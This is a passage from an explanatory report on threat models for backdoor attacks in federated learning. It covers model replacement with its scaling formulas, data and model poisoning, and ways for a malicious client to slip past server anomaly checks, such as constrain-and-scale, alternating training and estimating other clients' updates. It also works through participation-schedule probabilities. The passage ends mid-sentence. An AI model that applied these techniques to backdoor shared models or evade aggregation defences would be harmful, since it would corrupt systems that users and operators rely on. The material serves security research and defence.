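# Threat models for backdoor attacks in federated learning: one attacker, no collusion, one malicious client per round

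## What is a federated backdoor attack, and what must its threat model state?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which merges the changes from all parties. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced the algorithm that most later work builds on. By 2019 Google was using federated learning for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for the "Hey Siri" voice classifier, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

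The participants in federated learning are called clients. The server never sees their data or their training, so it can do little to check how a client produced the model update it sent. A dishonest client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the shared model give an attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and work normally on the rest. How well the attack works depends on what the attacker can do, and researchers make very different assumptions about that. One common set of assumptions is that the attacker controls a single client, has no partners and no access to the server, and that at most one malicious client takes part in any round of training. These terms are imprecise, and defining them requires first explaining how federated training works.

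### One round of federated averaging

Let N be the number of clients in the whole system, K the number that the server selects for one round, and M the number of malicious clients (clients under an attacker's control) among the N. Papers use these letters in conflicting ways: McMahan and colleagues write K for the whole population. In round t:

1. The server selects K clients, usually at random. Call this set $S_t$.
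2. It sends each of them the current shared model, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are $w_t$.
3. Each client i trains that model on its own $n_i$ examples, often for several passes, and ends up with a local model $w_i$.
4. The client returns its update, the difference $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$.
5. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i, \qquad n = \sum_{i \in S_t} n_i$$

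This rule is federated averaging. McMahan and colleagues average the returned models instead of the updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

The weights affect how much a malicious client can influence the global model. Suppose K is 10 and every selected client holds 500 examples. Each update then has a weight of one tenth, and nine honest updates dilute the malicious one. (An attacker can counter the dilution by scaling up its update before sending it, a technique called model replacement.) But if the malicious client claims to hold 4,500 examples, as many as the other nine together, its weight rises to one half, and the server cannot look at the data to check. Many security studies therefore give every selected client the same weight, 1/K. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do so for this reason in *BackFed*, a benchmark that reruns published attacks and defences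 under common settings, and they note that other studies keep the original weights. Two papers that report an attack on "federated averaging" can therefore be using different rules.

Some versions also multiply the sum by a server learning rate η. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the plain sum of the updates by η/N. When η = N/K, the average of the local models replaces the shared model. Smaller values of η move the shared model only part of the way toward that average, and they also reduce how far a poisoned update moves it.

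Clients' data also differ, since people type differently and hospitals treat different patients. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Researchers usually simulate this by dividing a public dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an attack built for a single client, treats α = 0.1 as extreme, with most clients holding only a few classes of image, and α = 0.9 as mild. Non-IID data help an attacker hide because honest clients already return quite different models, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, so an unusual update is only weak evidence of an attack.

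### The backdoor and its two measures

A backdoor's trigger is the input feature that activates it. In an image example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a classifier recognises ordinary cars correctly but labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. In their text example, a keyboard's word predictor completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose, which could be an advertisement.

In both examples the trigger is part of the scene or sentence itself, so an innocent user's unaltered input can activate the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these semantic backdoors. Many other experiments stamp a small pattern of pixels onto the image, so the attacker must alter each input once the model is in use. A physical object can also carry the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) mentions a sticker that makes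 a street-sign detector read a stop sign as a speed limit.

An attacker wants two things at once, so studies report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of backdoor inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks that use several clients, define it for images as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_w(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

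where $f_w$ is the model, x a test image with true label y, g the trigger stamped onto it, and $y^*$ the attacker's target label. The condition $y \neq y^*$ leaves out images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a clean and accurate model would score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set simply by being right.

The other number is main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. A model that labels every image a bird has an attack success rate of 100%, but it is too inaccurate to deploy.

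A high attack success rate is evidence of a planted backdoor only when compared with the rate before poisoning began. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that tunes its trigger against the shared model, on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes). The success rate reached as much as 60% before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates, because the trigger alone could fool a clean model. The timing of the later measurement also matters. Lian and colleagues call success "exposure" while poisoned updates are still arriving and "persistence" once they have stopped.

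### Millions of phones, or a few dozen hospitals

Federated systems come in two main kinds, and a single malicious client means something different in each.

In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical sizes of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 selected per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds of training. They expect each device to take part probably only once in a training task. In a cross-silo system, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. There are typically 2 to 100 of them, and each can take part in every round. In this report's notation, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes K as far smaller than N in cross-device systems and equal to N in cross-silo systems.

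One malicious phone may therefore get a single chance to send a poisoned update, while one malicious hospital in a consortium of ten can send one in every round, with about a tenth of the weight each time. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) explicitly uses the second arrangement, in which all clients take part in every round, so at least one attacker is always present.

Much of the experimental work fits neither kind. Dao and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, and Lian and colleagues simulate N = 100 clients and select K = 10 per round. The number of clients matches a large consortium, but the sampling matches a fleet of phones. The benchmark's text task, with 83,293 Reddit users and 100 selected per round, comes closer to a real cross-device system.

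### What a threat model has to fix

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the defender can do in return. Khan and colleagues organize theirs by goal, knowledge and capabilities, while Qin and colleagues use goal, capabilities and system environment. These headings are too coarse for federated backdoors, because "capabilities" covers several choices that researchers make separately. A threat model for these attacks must specify at least eight things.

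- Goal. Which inputs should produce which output, and for how long? Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round. Qin and colleagues want it to survive long after the attack.
- Control over data and training. In data poisoning the attacker changes a client's training examples and lets the training run as intended. In model poisoning the attacker also changes the training procedure, or edits the update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues grant all of this, plus the freedom to change tactics from round to round.
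- Knowledge. Any selected client receives the shared model. Beyond that, the attacker of Dao and colleagues knows nothing of the server's aggregation rule or of other clients, whereas Khan and colleagues by default let theirs know the rule and see the honest clients' updates.
- Number of malicious clients, M. Qin and colleagues set it at one. Dao and colleagues use 10% of all clients, and Khan and colleagues 20%, which they describe as a common benchmark.
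- Coordination. Do malicious clients share triggers, data or updates? Dao and colleagues allow them to share triggers and updates.
- Participation schedule. In which rounds do malicious clients take part, and how many at a time? Under random selection the number in a round can be anything from zero to the smaller of M and K, as Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023) note in *FedGrad*. In other experiments the researcher simply places malicious clients in chosen rounds.
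- Attack window. This is the span of rounds during which malicious clients send poisoned updates. It is 50 rounds for Qin and colleagues and 300 for Dao and colleagues, who open it only after the shared model has finished learning its main task.
- The server. Does it see every update separately, or only their sum? Does it hold clean data of its own for checking? Dao and colleagues assume an honest server that sees each update and has no clean data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that real systems use secure aggregation, cryptography that reveals only the sum, and a server of that kind cannot single out a suspicious update.

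Labels are a poor substitute for these answers. "Black-box", for example, can refer to limits on the attacker's control or on the attacker's knowledge. In the survey's list of terms, a black-box attacker can only replace the local dataset. Qin and colleagues use the term for an attacker who fully controls local training and the update but doesn't know the server's defences or other clients' updates.

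Authors often omit some of the eight. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen peer-reviewed papers that test against the distributed backdoor attack, in which several malicious clients each train on one piece of the trigger. Four of the papers did not report how many clients attacked. Eight did not report whether those clients took part in every attack round by design or only when randomly selected. Without those two facts, a reader cannot work out how much poison reached the model. The sample was purposive, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, but the papers come from leading security and machine-learning venues.

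### Three meanings of "one attacker"

The phrase "one attacker" can refer to any of three assumptions: that one person or group controls any number of clients, that the attacker controls only one client, or that no round contains more than one malicious client.

| Assumption | What it limits | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or group is behind the attack | Who makes the decisions | M, and the number of malicious clients in a round | *Act in Collusion*: one entity, several clients |
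| The attacker controls one client | What each attacker holds | Whether there are other attackers, and how often the client takes part | Qin and colleagues: M = 1 |
| At most one malicious client per round | What reaches the server in any one round | M, and who controls the clients | Schedules that place one malicious client in every f-th round, which Dao and colleagues found in earlier studies |

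*Act in Collusion* (2024) assumes one attacker, but does not rule out collusion or limit each round to one malicious client. In its threat model, "a single adversarial entity" controls several malicious clients, each with its own trigger and target label, and coordinates them by deciding when each one attacks.

The third assumption can also hold when the second fails. If one person controls twenty clients and the experimenter places a different one in each round, the server never receives two malicious updates together. Yet the attacker can draw on twenty datasets and take part in every round, which a single phone could never do. Conversely, five strangers who each control one client may all act alone, without colluding, but M is 5, and a random draw can put two of them in the same round.

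If the whole system has only one malicious client (M = 1), no round can contain two, and that client has nobody to collude with. But M can still be greater than 1 when each round has at most one malicious client.

"One per round" can mean at most one, exactly one or at least one. In the "persistent" version of the attack in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), one or more clients act maliciously in every round of the attack period. Qin and colleagues study a much weaker attacker, a single client that they expect to take part in about five of the 50 rounds in the attack window, because the server selects 10% of clients at random in each round. The description "a malicious client attacks during the window" fits both set-ups, but the first has roughly ten times as many poisoned rounds.

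Published threat models do conflate these meanings. *FAROS* (2026), a defence paper, introduces "an attacker acting as a malicious client", which reads like M = 1. But its system description has the attacker controlling c malicious clients among the k that the server selects in a round. The value of c determines how many of the averaged updates are poisoned, and readers can't infer it from the phrase "a malicious client".

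## What can an attacker do with one client and no access to the server?

In the narrowest case, M = 1, the attacker owns one phone or works inside one hospital, and has no partners and no access to the server. Their control is limited to that one client, where they can do almost anything.

### From bad data to a forged update

An attacker who can edit the client's update can also change its training, and one who can change the training can also change the data.

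The attacker's weakest option is to poison the client's training data, by relabelling local examples or adding new ones. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tried this with ten clients that all took part in every round. They gave one client as many as 1,000 mislabelled copies of a single image, first identical and then with slight random noise. The shared model never learned the wrong label. They report that about 50 poisoned examples are enough in centralised training. The difference comes from averaging, which dilutes the one poisoned update with nine honest ones.

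Other kinds of backdoor may not require the attacker to enlarge the update. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) reports that an attacker can plant a trojan pattern, a small mark stamped on the image, without doing so. But when Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried data poisoning with a pixel pattern on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 10%, the same as guessing. So if data poisoning fails in one set-up, that is only weak evidence that it will fail in another.

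An attacker who can replace the training program can also change the number of passes over the data, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the malicious client trains for six passes where honest clients train for two. Its learning rate starts at half the honest clients' rate and drops tenfold every two passes. The small steps keep the backdoored model close to the shared one, which helps the backdoor survive later rounds. In their text task, the client computes the loss only on the last word of the trigger sentence, so that training changes little in the model besides its prediction of that word.

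The loss can also reward looking normal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their version constrain-and-scale:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second penalises whatever the server would treat as abnormal, such as distance from the shared model. The weight α, which is between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter, balances the two terms. The attacker has to know how the server detects anomalies to write the second term. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker knows this, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works.

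Finally, the attacker can edit the finished update directly. In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) increase the weights along the network path that the trigger activates most strongly, and stop as soon as main-task accuracy starts to fall. The early attacks worked because of a much simpler edit, multiplying the whole update by a large number.

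### What "no access to the server" rules out

A lone attacker has no access to the other clients' data and updates or to the server's aggregation rule and settings, and cannot influence which clients the server selects. The settings include the number of clients, the server learning rate and any filter on incoming updates.

An attacker with one client also cannot choose who receives the backdoor, because whatever they plant goes into the one model that all clients receive. *Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious server can target a single client. The server stores the models that anonymous clients submit over many rounds and uses them to generate imitations of each client's data. It trains a second network on those imitations to recognise which submissions come from the intended victim. It then sends the victim a backdoored model and everyone else a clean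 one.

Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, justify assuming an honest server on the grounds that a rational operator has no reason to damage its own model. This argument doesn't cover an intruder on the server or a dishonest employee, so a threat model with no server access excludes those attackers without showing that they are unlikely.

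Papers also differ on whether the attacker knows the server's settings, which it cannot control. The attack by Shi and colleagues requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of other clients' training. In the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker cannot control the rule but sometimes knows it, as with constrain-and-scale. Every client receives some settings anyway. In the differentially private training that Bagdasaryan and colleagues test, which limits each client's influence to protect privacy, the server tells all clients the maximum update size.

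### What the shared model gives away

Each time the server selects the malicious client, it sends that client the current shared model. The attacker can test the model on inputs containing the trigger to see whether an earlier attack worked, and can keep a copy. By comparing copies from different rounds, the attacker can work out roughly how the other clients' updates changed the model in between.

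Suppose the client took part in round s, sent the update $\Delta_m$, and next takes part in round t. Let p be the weight that the server gave its update. The change in the shared model over those rounds, minus the attacker's own contribution, must come from everyone else, so their average effect per round is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{w_t - w_s - p\,\Delta_m}{t - s}$$

Bhagoji and colleagues call this the previous-step estimate and use it to guess what the other clients will do next. (Their printed formula leaves out p, but their definitions require it.) If the client takes part in every round, the calculation gives the other clients' exact combined contribution in the last round. If ten rounds have passed since the client last took part, it gives only an average over ten groups of clients. The attacker also has to know or guess p, which depends on the server's settings. The result is always a total,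 so nobody can work out a single client's update from it.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that last round's total predicts the new one well when the shared model is close to convergence, because honest updates are then small and change little from one round to the next.

Shi and colleagues instead use stored models to find the largest change in each weight between consecutive rounds over a recent window. Weights that hardly change are good places for a backdoor, because honest clients are unlikely to overwrite them. Among those, the attacker picks the weights that matter a lot for the trigger and little for ordinary inputs. The attacker can calculate this from the shared model and their own data.

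This method requires the shared model from consecutive rounds, and Shi and colleagues assume that the server sends it to every client in each round. This assumption makes no difference in their two tasks with ten clients, because the server selects ten clients per round by default. Their other two tasks have 51 and 100 clients. If the server sent the model only to selected clients in those tasks, the attacker would miss some rounds, so the assumption lets the attacker see more of the training.

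The attacker can also infer some of the server's settings. To find out how much to enlarge an update, they can increase the factor each time they take part and check the backdoor in the next model they receive. Bagdasaryan and colleagues offer two methods for estimating a secret limit on the size of updates. One is to send larger and larger updates until the server bans the client, which suits only an attacker with more than one client. The other, which an attacker with one client can use, is to train several models locally on deliberately difficult inputs and measure how large honest updates can get. In the text task, only the largest 5% of honest updates exceeded the resulting estimate.

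### Model replacement

The best-known use of these powers follows directly from the averaging formula, here in the version with a server learning rate η:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i \in S_t}\Delta_i$$

Let X be a backdoored model that the attacker has trained. If the attacker's client follows the protocol and sends the difference $X - w_t$, this update moves the shared model by only $\frac{\eta}{N}(X - w_t)$. With N = 100, K = 10 and η = 10, that is one tenth of the way to X, and with η = 1 it is one hundredth. The nine honest updates move the model in other directions at the same time.

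The attacker wants the new shared model to be X itself. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_m = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{i \neq m}\Delta_i$$

where the sum runs over the honest clients in the round. The attacker cannot see that sum. But late in training the honest updates largely cancel each other out, so the attacker can drop it and send

$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

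This is model replacement. The factor N/η exactly cancels the dilution:

| Server learning rate η | Effect of an unscaled malicious update | Factor needed, N/η |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the average of the ten local models replaces the shared model) | 1/10 of the way to X | 10 |
| 1 (the shared model moves a tenth of the way to that average) | 1/100 of the way to X | 100 |

The simplified update ignores the honest clients, so putting it back into the averaging formula gives a new shared model of X plus $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i \neq m}\Delta_i$. The added term is what the honest clients would have contributed anyway. It is small late in training but large early on, when the honest updates in the following rounds are also large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds quickly disappear from the model.

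The factor depends on K only if η does. Under plain averaging, η = N/K, so the factor is K. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they hold, the factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the number the malicious client claims, as in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). A client that claims half of all the examples only needs to double its update.

The attacker needn't get the factor exactly right. In the text task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the full factor was 100, but smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not ruin the model's accuracy. This helps a lone attacker, who may know neither N nor η.

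The method's weakness is the size of its update. If $X - w_t$ is about as long as an honest update, the scaled version is 10 or 100 times as long as the others in the round. A server that sees updates separately can measure this difference. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reports that even a simple cap on update length considerably limits the attacks known at the time.

Secure aggregation would hide the length of each update, but the server would still see the shared model before and after the round and could measure an unusually large jump between them. It could then suspect a malicious update, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues claim that it could not detect one in the sum. The server would not know which client to exclude, and an accuracy test might not help, since the attacker trains X to do well on the main task.

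Even if the server sees each update, the variety among honest clients gives the attacker some cover. Bagdasaryan and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model that had already reached 91% accuracy, trained it for 100 more rounds, and tested every model that clients submitted. Of the 100 clients, 28 submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than chance. A server that rejected inaccurate models would lose many honest contributions. This is a good reason not to filter by accuracy when data is uneven, but a much weaker reason to accept an update 100 times too long. If the server limits the length of updates, the attacker can choose a smaller scaling factor that brings the update just up to the limit, which weakens the backdoor somewhat.

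### One poisoned update in the first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018; final version 2020) tested model replacement on two tasks. The image task used CIFAR-10 with N = 100, K = 10 and η = 1, which gives a factor of 100. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. CIFAR-10 contains only 30, 21 and 12 such images respectively. The researchers held back three of each kind for testing and gave the rest to the malicious client. The text task used 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of them per round, with η = 800, so the factor was again about 100. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

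The single-shot test had one malicious client in one round, with five clean rounds before it and 95 after. The attack success rate jumped to almost 100% in both tasks as soon as the server merged the update, and main-task accuracy did not drop. The success rate then declined, faster for some backdoors than for others. Data poisoning on the same schedule failed to plant a backdoor.

However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 figure on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out photographs, and no honest client had any images with the backdoor feature. They say that when honest clients have similar images, the attack still works but the backdoor doesn't last as long.

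They also planted a pixel pattern by model replacement, which data poisoning had failed to do. The attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images, because with fewer the backdoored model labelled most inputs as birds. That is two fifths of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and forty times the 500 that an average client among 100 holds. Although this attacker controls only one client's training program, it is hardly the ordinary participant that M = 1 suggests.

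In another set of experiments, the server selected clients at random for 100 rounds, and the share of clients that the attacker controlled varied. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. There were 100 clients, so the attacker with 1% had a single client, which would have been selected about ten times.

The most quoted comparison comes from the text task, which had 80,000 clients. Model replacement needed control of 8 clients to reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%, whereas data poisoning needed 400. However, the paper contradicts the second figure in its results section, which gives the shares as 0.01% and 2.5%; 2.5% of 80,000 is 2,000 clients. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients, depending on which figure is correct.

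The experiments also used eight malicious clients rather than one, and any selected in the same round colluded by dividing the backdoored update among themselves. But each round selects 100 of 80,000 clients, so the eight would be selected about once in total over 100 rounds, on average. The result therefore mostly measures the effect of a single poisoned update. The other seven clients make it more likely that the update is sent soon, since a lone client would wait 800 rounds on average.

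Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not think defenders should count on a lone attacker. They criticise Auror, an earlier defence that groups similar updates and discards the outliers, for assuming a single attacker, which they call "unrealistic in federated learning". They allow the attacker "one or several" participants.

### One malicious client and no collusion

Bhagoji and colleagues use the stricter formulation, in which the attacker controls exactly one client and doesn't collude. (The abstract of the conference version, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2019), is a little looser and describes a small number of malicious clients, "usually 1".) They wanted to know whether even a highly constrained attacker could succeed, so they also gave all clients data from the same distribution, which would make honest updates resemble each other and a malicious one stand out.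 They did allow the attacker some extra data from that distribution.

Their main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothes and shoes. All ten clients took part in every round. The attacker tried to make the shared model label one particular sandal image as a sneaker. The attack used no trigger, so it is not quite a backdoor in the usual sense. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues remark that one wrong answer would hardly affect a real service, although the same techniques can target a whole class of examples.

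The basic attack trains the client's model to give the wrong label and multiplies the resulting update by ten, the inverse of the client's weight. From the third round onwards, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still converged to good overall accuracy. The attack reduced main-task accuracy more on a second dataset, where the task is to predict income from census records. Accuracy there fell from 84.8% to about 80%.

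Bhagoji and colleagues then assumed that the server checks each update's effect on accuracy and its distance from the other updates. For the accuracy check, the server compares the model the update would produce with a model built from everyone else's updates. The basic attack fails both checks. To pass them, the attacker adds two terms to the loss: ordinary training on correctly labelled data, and a penalty for distance from the other clients' average update in the previous round. The attacker applies the tenfold boost only to the part of the update that serves the attack, whereas model replacement scales the whole update. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

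An improved version follows each boosted step towards the wrong label with ten steps that make the update look like an honest client's. It passed both checks in almost every round but took effect more slowly than the basic attack. The shared model's confidence in the wrong label did not become high until the fourth round.

The attacker can do better still by predicting the other clients. With the previous-step estimate in hand, it starts its local training from the point to which it expects the others to move the shared model, instead of from the model it received. The shared model's confidence in the wrong label then rose faster:

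| Round | Basic attack | Basic attack with estimate | Alternating attack | Alternating attack with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The estimate matters most for the alternating attack in its first rounds, and it adds little to the basic attack by round 4. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried the more obvious correction, which the exact formula for model replacement suggests. They finished the attack and then subtracted a scaled estimate of the honest updates, but this weakened the attack and disturbed the shared model's training. These figures come from a client present in every round, which is when the estimate works best.

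They also ran the harder case, with 100 clients and ten selected at random. The wrong label now disappeared in some rounds with only honest clients, but the basic attack had succeeded by the end of training. Having less data hurt the alternating attack, since each client now had about 600 images instead of 6,000.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that a boosted attack fades quickly from the shared model, so the attacker of Bhagoji and colleagues must take part in every round. The disappearing label in these runs supports the claim that the attack fades, but the final result shows that occasional participation can be enough for this modest goal. Bhagoji and colleagues object that model replacement fails before the shared model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that it can work in any round, but that backdoors inserted early don't last.

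Two aggregation rules built to tolerate faulty clients also failed to stop the one malicious client among ten. Krum adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, and it picked the malicious one in 26 of 40 rounds. Krum doesn't dilute the chosen update by averaging, so the attacker needed to boost it by only a factor of two. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The basic attack reached a confidence of about 0.9 against it in 11 of 14 rounds without boosting, but the alternating attack did not work.

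### Attacks after model replacement

Later work kept the lone attacker but largely stopped scaling the whole model. Shi and colleagues explain that this is because the attacker trains X on one client's examples, so X may do badly on everyone else's, and a shared model forced to become X would have the same weakness. Their own attack trains the backdoor into a small share of the weights, the rarely changing ones described above, and freezes the rest.

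They tested it on four tasks, including eye-disease detection and loan prediction. In every task, the attacker altered fewer than a fifth of the weights, and the backdoor still worked on more than 88% of trigger inputs ten rounds after the attack. In loan prediction, main-task accuracy fell by about 4.3%, compared with 21.3% when the attacker used all the weights. The 21.3% figure comes from a variant of their own attack that stands in for model replacement, not from a direct rerun of the earlier method. But in face recognition, where a single client held all of a person's pictures, accuracy still dropped by more than 20% in the attack round.

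Other attacks try to make better use of rare chances to take part. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) designs each update around what other users are likely to send afterwards. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. It also warns that a lone client has to use more poisoned data than a group would, which makes it easier to detect, and that its backdoor may fade as other clients send later updates.

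## How often does the attacker take part, and what does "one malicious client per round" assume?

A lone attacker can poison the shared model only in rounds when the server selects their client. In a simulation, the researcher sets how often this happens by choosing a participation schedule.

### The schedules in use

Most experiments use one of five schedules.

- Single-shot. A malicious client sends a poisoned update in one round of the researcher's choosing, usually scaled up as in model replacement.
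- Every round. One malicious client attacks in each round of the attack window. Papers also call this a continuous or persistent attack.
- Fixed frequency. One malicious client attacks every f rounds, so f = 1 means every round and f = 10 means one round in ten.
- Random sampling. The attacker controls M of the N clients, the server selects K at random, and any malicious clients among those K attack. Another name for this is a fixed pool.
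- On-off. Malicious clients alternate between attacking and training honestly.

Only random sampling leaves the attacker's appearances to chance. Under the other four schedules, the researcher writes the timetable.

The terms "single-shot" and "multi-shot" are not used consistently. Dao and colleagues use "multi-shot" for earlier attacks in which all malicious clients take part continuously during the attack window, but their own multi-shot experiments mostly use random sampling, which they consider more practical. In their single-shot attack, all the malicious clients take part in only one round, but the attacker can have more than one client, and has ten on CIFAR-10. If all ten took part in the same round, they would be the only clients in it. The description doesn't specify whether they do, but Dao and colleagues explain one single-shot result by the similarity between malicious updates,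 which requires at least two in the same round.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues propose the on-off schedule in *Never Too Late*, arguing that single-shot and continuous attacks are too conspicuous. Their attackers set the length of the off interval, during which they behave honestly, and the ratio of attacking to honest behaviour. A longer off interval gives honest updates more time to cancel the poison, while a higher ratio injects more poison and makes detection more likely. In their first test, with 100 clients and ten per round, three colluding attackers made five attacks with an off interval of three rounds. The attack success rate reached 92% within the first four attacks.

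An attacker can behave honestly when selected, but it cannot attack in a round for which the server hasn't selected it. With three malicious clients among 100, a random round includes at least one of them 27% of the time. The chance that five rounds fixed in advance each include at least one is about 0.15%. The on-off timetable therefore gives the attackers some control over selection that they would not have under random sampling.

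Some attacks work only if the attacker takes part in many rounds. *RoFL* (2021) tests an attacker who takes part in every round against a server that limits the length of updates. The attacker could still plant a backdoor on rare inputs, but backdoor accuracy reached 50% only after 75 rounds on one image task and 500 on another. A lone client that the server selects in one round out of ten would need about 750 and 5,000 rounds to take part that many times, and might need more to reach the same accuracy if the backdoor faded between its turns.

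### How many malicious clients a random round contains

If the server picks K of the N clients uniformly and without replacement, the number of malicious clients in a round, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr[X = x] = \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{K-x}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to pick x malicious and K − x honest clients, and the denominator is the number of all possible selections. The average number of malicious clients per round is MK/N. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* uses this model for its random-sampling attacks, and *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) uses it for a group of colluding clients.

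For a lone attacker (M = 1), the formula reduces to a K/N chance of selection per round. At 10% per round, the five selections that Qin and colleagues expect in 50 rounds are an average. The chance of two or fewer is about 11%, the chance of eight or more is about 12%, and the chance of none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. One run can easily have four times as many poisoned updates as another, so a paper that uses this schedule should report how often the server selected the attacker.

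With more malicious clients, some rounds contain several:

| N | K | M | Average per round | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 3,383 | 30 | 11 | 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 3,383 | 30 | 112 | 1 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

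Under random sampling with more than one malicious client, "at most one per round" is only an approximation. It is a good one when malicious clients are so rare that a round includes about 0.1 of them on average. With four malicious clients among 100 and 10 clients sampled per round, only about 5% of rounds include more than one malicious client, but the chance of at least one such round in 50 is about 92%.

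The last row describes a large fleet of phones. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* gives ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round, as a realistic size. An attacker with 0.1% of ten million phones controls 10,000. If the server selects 1,000 phones per round, those 10,000 are just enough to average one malicious client per round. Even then, more than a third of rounds contain none and about a quarter contain two or more.

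An attacker who owns one phone in that fleet is selected once every 10,000 rounds on average. The chance of being selected at least once is about 5% over 500 rounds of training and 63% over 10,000. A single-shot experiment gives this attacker a realistic number of poisoned updates, but it assumes that the attacker is selected, and at a moment that suits the attack.

Chance matters even more for attacks that need several clients at once. With four malicious clients among 100, a round contains all four about 0.005% of the time, or once in roughly 18,700 rounds. Dao and colleagues found that the distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger among several clients, depends heavily on those clients being selected in the same round. In the original experiments, the attackers took part simultaneously at a fixed frequency, and the split trigger was stronger than an ordinary one. Under random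 sampling on CIFAR-10, with the same number of trigger pixels and no defence, the split trigger was weaker, with an average success rate of 37.8% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, compared with 58.2% for the ordinary one. When Dao and colleagues restored the original participation conditions, the split trigger became stronger and lasted longer.

Real servers don't select clients quite uniformly. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* mentions that the server may require a phone to be connected to a power source. An attacker who leaves the phone plugged in would then be eligible more often than most honest users. If only a tenth of phones were eligible at any time, a phone that was always eligible would have ten times the average chance of selection. The server may also drop slow clients, so an attacker whose method requires a lot of extra computation may take part less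 often.

### What one malicious client in every round grants

Suppose that all selected clients have equal weight and the attacker does not scale the update. A lone client takes part in T rounds with probability K/N each time and has a weight of 1/K whenever it does. Its expected total weight over the T rounds is

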